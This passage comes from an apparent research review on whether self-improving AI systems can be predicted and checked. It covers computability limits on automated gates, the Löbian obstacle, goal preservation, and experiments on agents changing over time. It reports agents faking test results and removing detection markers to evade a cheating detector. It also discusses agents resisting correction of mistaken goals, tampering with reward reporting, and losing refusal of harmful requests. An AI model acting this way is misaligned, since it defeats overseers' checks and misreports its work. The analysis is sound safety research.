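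For much the same reason, Sia prefers choices that lead to further choices. If she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and must stop when she takes one, she passes up the first nine times out of ten. But this preference differs from a drive to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she would pull the trigger under most random sets of desires.

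These results depend heavily on the assumption that desires are random, which Gallow makes because Bostrom's argument treats an AI's goals as close to arbitrary. An agent with random desires values each complete history of the world independently of the others. Companies do not build systems like that. A system trained to increase a company's profits, for example, would tend to prefer histories with more profit, and money and computing power would help it in many situations. Gallow agrees that training a system for a task might well make it want to do that task, but sets the point aside.

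Instrumental convergence gives only weak predictions about an agent when nothing is known about its goals, but better ones when something is. Someone who knows only that a system has a large, long-running project can reasonably expect it to seek resources and to avoid being switched off before the project is done. The same forecast would be wrong for a robot fetching milk. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's probable goal by looking for a simple description of what its past actions have brought about. This works for a chess program that has won a thousand games, but it is riskier for a system that has only acted in tests, where several different goals might lead to the same good behaviour.

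### Whether capable systems fail consistently

Even a known goal is little help if the system pursues it erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail in a consistent direction, as a system with the wrong goal would, or in a scattered way. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

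Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes have no consistent direction scores 1.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time they asked it the same question about being disconnected.

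In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so to account for the possibility that difficulty explained this, the researchers also compared longer- and shorter-than-median attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias (systematic error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent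 error).

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that their measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never failed.

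The algebra supports this objection. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p. Its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that passes nine times in ten therefore gets a higher incoherence score (0.9) than one that passes once in ten (0.1), though nobody would call it less coherent. Over many tests, the score depends both on accuracy and on whether the failures fall on the same tests each time. But some of the apparent rise in incoherence with model size could come from larger models getting more answers right. The finding about length is stronger, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

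RobertM also notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models on one benchmark, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. In a reply made on their behalf, the researchers conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of how consistent a model's errors are across separate attempts.

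Another criticism in the post is that the study assumes AI systems don't scheme, meaning hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answers that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. That is true if the scheming happens during the tests, but a system that behaved well in every test and schemed only afterwards would show neither bias nor variance in them.

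Random failures are predictable in a different way from failures caused by a wrong goal, so it matters to a forecaster which kind dominates. Suppose an agent fails at 2% of its jobs, at random and independently. Nobody can predict which job will fail next, but a company that gives the agent 10,000 jobs can expect about 200 failures, and the total will usually be within 30 of that. If the agent has a wrong goal that affects its behaviour only in some rare situation, its record may be perfect until that situation comes up, and then every copy may fail at once.

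Averaging repeated attempts also reduces random failure. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over E attempts at a science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. But averaging works only when the agent can try again, so it can't correct an irreversible action such as deleting a company's database.

These findings weaken the assumption that a capable system pursues its goal steadily through a long task, at least for 2025 models. But larger models also made fewer errors in total, so the findings don't make results unpredictable. A forecaster can become more confident that a system will succeed and still not be able to predict how it would fail.

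### When the rules are unknown

In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person already plays perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the game as an example of containing an agent, which means being able to think of everything it might do. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot do this. It need not be more capable than people overall, since a fairly weak program can still surprise them by searching options they find hard to explore.

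In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but could not tell from the drawing that the machine would work, because nobody then knew the physics behind it.

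Even without understanding the drawing, the eleventh-century householder could predict that a competent engineer who promised a cool house would deliver one, but not that some of the gases in such machines would damage the ozone layer. Strong uncontainability therefore leaves the intended result fairly predictable but makes side effects very hard to predict. It also makes forecasts that something is impossible less reliable. "Nobody could cool a house in August without water or ice" would have seemed a safe prediction at the time.

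A forecaster may also think they know the rules when they don't. *Real is rich* points out that someone playing chess in the real world can bribe the opponent, swap pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated. The stronger player might still win, as forecast, but not in the way the forecaster had in mind. An AI told to raise its score on a test has similar options if it can access the computer that keeps the score.

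How often people will face strong uncontainability depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* notes that it does not hold in games like noughts and crosses, but gives two reasons to expect it in many other domains. First, some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and have surprised people before. Second, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although their brains were no different, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the rules that matter.

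Yampolskiy quotes a counterargument that some domains are already well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that, because of chaos, more intelligence alone would not let a machine forecast next month's weather day by day. Both limits are more trustworthy than a claim that no AI could talk a guard into opening a door, because nobody has an equally exact theory of how people respond to persuasion.

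### What a wider gap does to a forecast

Suppose a company tells a highly capable AI agent to cut a data centre's electricity bill by 20% within a month. If a saving of that size is possible, the more capable the agent is, the more confident the company can be of getting it. The company can also rely on physical limits, such as the least energy a given cooling system needs to remove a given amount of heat. And if the agent has done thousands of similar jobs, its past failure rate is a reasonable guide to its chance of failing on this one.

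The company would be much less able to predict how the agent will save the money. It might find a better cooling schedule, but it might also switch off backup equipment or move work to another site, creating costs elsewhere. All three methods would meet the stated target. A more capable agent can find more such methods, which makes the forecast that the bill will fall more reliable but may make it harder to predict that nothing else will go wrong. The company can reduce this problem by specifying what must stay the same, but only for things it thinks to mention.

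Self-improvement makes this harder because the agent keeps changing. As Arbital notes, anyone who approves the design of a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could approve its design with confidence because they had written the procedure it used to search for winning moves. Engineers who train a large neural network know far less about how it chooses its actions, so they must rely more on its record. If a laboratory replaces its model every month, no model has more than a month's record, and using its predecessor's record means assuming that the goals did not change along with the abilities.

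## What mathematics proves about checking self-changes in advance

A laboratory that cannot rely on a new model's record might try to examine the model itself before switching it on. Several theorems limit what such an examination can establish. Each one rules out much less than people sometimes claim when they cite these theorems as proof that nobody can check a self-improving system.

### No checker works for every program

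In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to report correctly, for every possible program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Suppose someone did write such a program, H. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping for ever if H predicts that D will finish and stopping if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

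In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every property of a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, provided that some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no procedure can give a correct answer in finite time for every program.

The proof turns a behaviour checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a laboratory has a checker that can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. For any program P, the laboratory can write a program Q that first runs P in a sealed simulation, where P can't touch any real files, and then deletes a file. Q deletes a file if and only if P finishes. Running the checker on Q would therefore show whether P finishes, and no program can determine that for every P. With small adjustments, the same construction works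 for any behaviour the theorem covers.

Rice's theorem still allows many kinds of checks. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly never delete a file. A checker can also avoid ever giving a wrong answer if it is allowed to say "don't know" about some programs. Checkers can measure features of the code itself, such as its length, and can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for that many steps.

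The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker could in principle wait that long to see whether the machine stops. But even 300 bits allow about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting doesn't help in practice.

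For self-improvement, the theorem matters most if a system searches arbitrary programs for better versions of itself. Yampolskiy notes that the system would then need to test each program for a property such as being very intelligent, and no test can do this for all programs. Programs designed for a purpose can avoid this problem, but Yampolskiy points out that it may still be unclear whether a change is an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, someone has to decide which game matters more.

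### When there is no shortcut

Even if a checker is allowed to run a program, it may be unable to get the answer sooner than the program does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through all of them. If an AI system's behaviour is irreducible in this sense, a laboratory can learn exactly what it will do only by running it or an equivalent simulation.

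Yampolskiy takes his example of a process that is predictable only in outline from *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers grouped the cells into blocks, described each block with a single symbol, and looked for a simpler rule that would predict how the blocks change without using the details inside them. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

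Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if you divide the row into blocks of three cells and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule: a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of ten 1-blocks surrounded by zeros therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and disappears after 15 steps. You can predict this without working out what any individual cell will do.

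This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, the researchers knew only rule 110 to be irreducible, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at a coarse level, but the only easy forecast Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it, which they called trivial, was that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. They also showed that part of an irreducible system can be predictable in a less trivial way, but they did so by combining rule 110 with a simple rule that runs independently of it.

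Even when an irreducible system is predictable in some respects, those may not be the useful ones. A laboratory might find a coarse rule for how many jobs its AI agents will finish in a month. But an agent copying its own weights to an outside machine would be a single event, and a coarse description may leave out the detail that determines whether it ever happens. The trivial forecast for rule 110, however, has the form a safety team wants, because it establishes that something will never happen.

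### A gate and a proposer that can predict it

Self-improvement is harder still to check because whatever writes the new program may know how the checker works. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop with two parts. A proposer suggests replacing the current agent, p, with a new one, q. A gate, V, examines both and must always accept or reject the change in finite time. The proposer might be an AI agent rewriting its own code, and the gate might be a set of automated tests or another AI reviewing the changes.

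Let J(p) be the true quality of agent p, which nobody needs to be able to calculate. An ideal gate would meet two requirements:

- **Soundness:** it accepts q only if J(q) > J(p), so it never lets through a change that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p), so it never blocks a real improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can meet both requirements for all programs. Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality: J is 1 if a program finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J is 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now let q be a program that does the following:

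1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and it has blocked an improvement. The program q needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such programs exist. The argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one behaviour above another.

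Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It adds a way to construct a program that defeats the gate by predicting the gate's decision. They see this as the formal counterpart of a familiar problem, in which an AI system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task well.

A second theorem shows that no search procedure can return a real improvement every time the proposer's list contains one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code. This rules out a weaker guarantee that a laboratory might accept in place of a correct decision on every proposal. The proposer can make a list whose first item outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and fill the rest with copies of p. If the procedure picks the first item, it has chosen something no better than p, and otherwise it has missed the only improvement on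 the list.

Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any proposal. A program without randomness could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the gate's probability of accepting, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code doesn't restore the guarantee either, because the program that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. Hiding the code may still help in practice, since a proposer with no information about the gate is very unlikely to produce that program by chance. But the protection wears off if the proposer receives feedback on which changes the gate accepts, because it can learn to predict the gate's other decisions.

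The theorems apply only to fully automated procedures, so they don't cover a check that consults a person. This doesn't show that people would do better. Someone reviewing a thousand changes a day could easily do worse than an automated test.

### What limits on testing restore

Moser and colleagues also show that limits on the candidates can restore a guarantee. If each candidate may run for at most T steps, the proposer may submit at most B candidates, and there is a time limit for producing each one, the gate can run them all and compare the results. It will then find an improvement whenever the candidates include one, and never accept a candidate that isn't an improvement. The program that defeated the earlier gates no longer works because it has to run the gate as part of its own code, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

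The guarantee now covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how much this restriction can matter, and the table works through it for six tasks. The benchmark counts only tasks that an agent completes within the time limit, while the true score also counts those it completes later.

| Version | Completed in time (benchmark score) | Completed late | Failed | True score |
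| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one task faster but makes the agent fail at another. The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the benchmark score, although the agent can do only half as much in the end. No part of the system is trying to fool the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody yet knows how fast such losses could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of those tests.

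Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that coding agents' scores on programming benchmarks do not match their potential for self-improvement. A check that always picks the highest-scoring version might therefore reject the one whose successors would have been best.

### How much data a changing learner needs

A change to a learning system affects what it can learn later as well as how well it performs now. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that changes how it learns can still learn reliably from a limited amount of data. The answer depends on capacity, a measure of how flexible a family of prediction rules is.

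The main measure of capacity here is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, a rule might answer "yes" where a curve is above zero and "no" where it is below. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can produce all four patterns for two points but can't produce "yes, no, yes" for three. Straight lines therefore have a capacity of 2. Polynomial curves of degree d cross zero at most d times, so their capacity is d + 1.

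Capacity matters because a family that can fit any pattern will fit the data even when there is nothing to learn. If you label eleven points by coin toss, some curve of degree 10 will match all the labels, but it won't help you predict a twelfth.

Let K be the capacity. Suppose you want a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the family, and you accept a probability δ of missing this target. Leaving out a constant and some slowly growing factors, the number of examples that guarantees this is

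m ≈ (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For an error rate within ten percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula then gives these figures:

| Highest degree of curve | Capacity K | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | about 500 |
| 9 | 10 | about 1,300 |
| 99 | 100 | about 10,300 |
| 999 | 1,000 | about 100,300 |

The omitted factors would change the actual numbers, but once K is large, ten times the capacity still requires about ten times the data.

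Suppose an agent can raise the degree of its curves whenever this improves the fit to its data. Each step looks like progress, but if nothing limits the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee that the agent has learned anything general. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every possible source of data still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of everything the agent could reach through its own changes.

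The limit on capacity has to apply to all the rules an agent can reach, so checking that each new version is simple enough on its own is not sufficient. A family that contains a single rule has a capacity of 0, because its one rule gives only one answer for any point. But an agent that can move between enough of these one-rule families can reach every possible rule.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that lets the agent adopt a change only if it reduces errors on separate test data by a set margin and the new version stays within a family whose capacity was capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. This also limits how many changes the agent can adopt. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the capped family has an error rate of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can adopt at most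 ten changes. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot loosen the gate. It might have reason to do so, because the cap blocks some changes that would raise its score.

The theorem is much more useful for determining when guarantees exist than for predicting when learning will succeed. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often learn far more from their data than worst-case formulas predict, partly because real data has regular patterns. The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, but an agent that acts in the world affects the data it sees later.

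A finite limit can also be too high to be useful. Programs of up to a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, have a combined capacity of at most about eight billion. An agent restricted to them would meet the theorem's condition, but the formula above would require about 800 billion examples.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the same researchers, applies the idea to correcting an AI system's behaviour. People can give only a limited number of corrections. If a system's capacity grows much faster than that number, the system might treat each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It would then pass tests that resemble the corrections and fail others. This risk is plausible, but the capacity theorem doesn't show that it will happen, for the same reason that it doesn't show that large neural networks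 will fail to learn.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

A gate can avoid false approvals by requiring a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a system. A Gödel machine runs one program for its ordinary task and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and the utility function it is meant to maximise. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving its code alone.

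If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for something better. A proof that the change is worth making therefore also shows that making it now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources, rather than just a small step that might lead to a dead end.

If its axioms were true, a Gödel machine would be unusually predictable in one respect: every change it made to itself would raise its expected utility. But nobody has a complete and accurate set of axioms for the world outside the machine. The machine also can't make an improvement unless it can prove that the change is one. Moser and colleagues show that any check of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine would never find a proof that lets it change.

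### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A system that relies on proofs faces a further problem when it considers a successor that also relies on proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes the obstacle for an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good.

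Let T be the system of axioms and rules that the agent uses for its proofs. The agent is considering a successor that would also use T. To approve the successor, it needs an argument like this:

1. The successor will depart from its default only if T proves that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The agent has to carry out this argument within T, so T would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, including 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous successor is safe. A consistent agent therefore can't complete the argument, and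 may have to reject even an obviously harmless change.

Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. People regularly rely on things they can't prove, as mathematicians do when they trust the usual axioms of arithmetic without a proof from those axioms that they are consistent. This counts against Schmidhuber's earlier argument that the limits of proof should not worry anyone because people can't do much either when no proof of a change's usefulness exists.

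Simply giving the agent more trust in its successors can go wrong. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It could reason that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it or have a good argument that a later successor will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. They add that an approach using probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same problem.

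One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system than the agent that approves it. An agent whose system is seven levels above the basic one can approve a successor whose system is six levels above the basic one, and so on, but this argument covers only seven rewrites. A more promising solution allows any number of rewrites but works only for limited kinds of claim, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by a given time. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

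People can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker fixed and letting only the rest of the system change. They can then trust the checker's axioms for their own reasons, and the checker never has to prove its own reliability. However, a fixed checker can't improve along with the system it checks.

The Löbian obstacle would matter most for an AI that required a proof before every change. Current AI systems don't work like this, and in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares write that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the research by arguing that proofs were the best available model of how an agent might reason in general terms about a smarter successor. The obstacle is therefore good evidence that a natural way of justifying self-improvement fails, but weak evidence about what today's AI systems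 will do.

### Choosing systems that people can check

Most of these theorems are about the worst case. They show that any general method of checking fails on some program or source of data, but an engineer can choose a program that is easier to check, just as a bridge designer can choose a structure that is easy to analyse. Programmers already write some critical software in a restricted style so that they can prove facts about it. Moser and colleagues accept this, and say that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted systems.

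This reply is right about what the theorems prove but less reassuring about large neural networks. Engineers mostly choose network designs that perform well rather than ones that are easy to check. Nobody knows how to express a requirement such as "never helps anyone make a weapon" precisely enough for a proof, a difficulty that has little to do with Rice's theorem.

The reply also assumes that the worst cases are rare. This is reasonable when people write programs without trying to defeat the checker, but less so when an AI system generates thousands of changes and keeps those that pass, because this amounts to a search for weaknesses in the checker. A better proposer is likely to find more of them. The gate theorem therefore becomes more relevant as AI takes over more of the work.

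Even if engineers can build systems that are easier to check, competition may discourage them from doing so. Suppose two laboratories each improve their models by 20% per generation. One does only quick tests and completes a generation every month, while the other checks more thoroughly and takes six weeks. After a year, the faster laboratory has completed 12 generations and made its model about 8.9 times better, while the careful one has completed eight and made its model about 4.3 times better. The careful laboratory is four months behind. Its managers might accept that delay if thorough checks prevented expensive failures, but it would be harder to accept if customers and investors mainly noticed the gap.

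Competition discourages some checks more than others. Time limits and fixed numbers of candidates slow development little, and laboratories need them anyway because a test that never ends is useless. Repeating tests with longer time limits slows it more. A strict cap on capacity could slow it the most, since much of the progress in modern AI has come from larger networks that learn well without worst-case guarantees. Competing laboratories can therefore probably keep bounded tests, but they may not be able to restrict themselves to models that they can prove safe. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce the disadvantage, except against rivals it did not cover.

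Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an AI system could write proofs while a small, fixed program checks them. A laboratory could use this for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls the model's access to other computers. If the hardware works as assumed, the proofs could establish which machines the model can reach, but not what it will do on them.

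## Whether goals and dispositions survive self-modification

Even if nobody can prove what a laboratory's next model will do, the laboratory may have good reason to expect it to behave like the previous one. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable agent normally protects its goals when it modifies itself, which is one part of the instrumental convergence thesis. If they are right, a system's methods may become unrecognisable over fifty generations while its aims stay the same, and someone who knows the first version's aims can predict a good deal about the final version.

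### Why an agent might protect its goals

Imagine an AI system whose goal is to reduce road deaths in a city. It could rewrite itself so that it aims for shorter journeys instead. The argument that it will decline, which Omohundro made in 2008, needs four premises:

1. The system has a definite goal and does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can foresee how the rewrite would change its later actions.
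3. It judges those later actions by the goal it has now.
4. A future version with a different goal would serve the present goal less well.

If the system rewrote its goal, it would raise speed limits, and more people would die. That outcome is worse by its current goal, so it does not change the goal.

The fourth premise usually holds, but not always. Suppose the city council offers to put the system in charge of every traffic light if it agrees to give some weight to journey times. If control of the lights would save enough lives, the system can reduce deaths by accepting a goal that puts slightly less weight on preventing them. An agent may therefore have reason to change its goal when people can see the goal and reward the change.

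In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues analyzed what happens when the second or third premise fails. In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the utility of each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. The most total discounted utility it can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The agent can also replace its utility function at every step.

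Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 permanently, whatever happens on the board. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. Playing well earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. After the edit, the agent would move at random and earn only 0.1 per step by its original utility function, or 1 in total. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of the edit.

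| Type of agent | How it values the edit | Leave the goal alone | Make the edit | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it would have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it would go on playing as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing that it would play worse | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

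Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. The result for the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it also acts optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are harmless by that standard. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal way of behaving leaves the agent unmodified, so other optimal ways could still include harmful modifications.

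This stability is a problem when the goal is mistaken, because a realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one and resists designers who try to fix it. If its designers meant it to keep learning what people want, it has reason to switch that learning off. The theorem also covers only changes the agent makes to its own goal or to how it chooses actions, not changes to the information it receives. The chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won, since that would raise its utility by the original standard.

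The result assumes an agent that has an exact utility function, optimises it perfectly and knows what each edit to itself would do. Today's language models are not like this. More importantly, they rarely decide how they will change. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, or a search program keeps whichever version scores best, and neither process checks the new version against the old version's goals. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that present systems will either keep or lose their dispositions, and experiments are needed to find out.

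### Systems that change by trial and error

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system is a coding agent that edits its own tools and working methods but not the weights of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the program picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive. That version studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature, writes it into its own code and then takes a benchmark test. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. When the unmodified original agent made all the edits, progress levelled off early.

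Some versions of the agent also learned to cheat by making up the results of tests they had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, adds that an agent would later read its own fake log and take it as evidence that its code worked.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this behavior. They put special markers in the record of every real tool use, and deducted points when a model copied those markers into ordinary text, which meant that it was faking tool use. The maximum score was 2. One version scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results. Another scored 2 after only two edits by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. It still faked tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it.

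The language model's weights did not change. The search changed the code around the model, favouring whatever code scored well. A system can therefore move away from what its makers intended even if the model's dispositions stay the same. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every edit. They had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, and saw more cheating when the code was visible.

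In that experiment, the search rewarded the cheat directly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful behavior that nobody had rewarded. They measured how often agents that improve through ordinary work refused harmful programming requests before the improvement, after it, and after an attempted repair.

| What the agent improved | Refusals before | Refusals after | After a repair |
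| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its memory, by noting lessons from three rounds of software repairs | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its workflow, over 20 rounds of programming exercises | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the workflow case, the cause was a seemingly harmless step in which the improved design generated three answers and chose among them. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful. Both repairs were simple instructions, one to treat memories as reference material rather than rules and the other to keep safety in mind when choosing, and they recovered only part of the loss.

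The speed of the loss also varied. When models trained on tasks they had set themselves, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a memory behaved well for about 50 rounds, but its behavior collapsed by round 60, after it gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds bring high ratings. A safety team could have extrapolated the gradual decline, but it could not have forecast the collapse from the agent's record because a single event set it off.

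These are changes in habits rather than ultimate goals, and some of the tests were small, with the collapse measured on ten questions. But refusing harmful requests is a disposition that a safety team wants to preserve, and ordinary improvement weakened it in every type of agent that the researchers compared before and after.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) found more stability, though in a gentler setting. Six language models could rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with a blank prompt and could draft a new one, try it in test conversations, adopt it, and then continue or stop. In some of the 54 runs the models had no assigned goal, and in others the goal was to become happier or better. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and one went to 101.

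Honesty, curiosity and clarity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, a later version of the prompt dropped the vocabulary of at least one core value that an earlier version had included. The four core values were honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty. Some of these losses may be only changes in wording. One Claude model, for example, cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

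This is only weak evidence that goals are preserved, because the same unchanged model wrote every version of its prompt and its preferences could shape each one. The prompts also do not show how the models would act. When Stroganov tested 20 of the changes that GPT-4o had made to itself, a blinded judge did not reliably prefer the new prompt's answer to the old one's in any case. GPT-5.1's changes made its answers worse more than twice as often as better, and the model did not detect this.

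### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor with new weights is a harder test of whether dispositions survive, because it can inherit them only through training. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They can filter out anything objectionable first, but Cloud and colleagues found that filtering may not be enough. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of the same model on only the numbers it produced. In some cases the student came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

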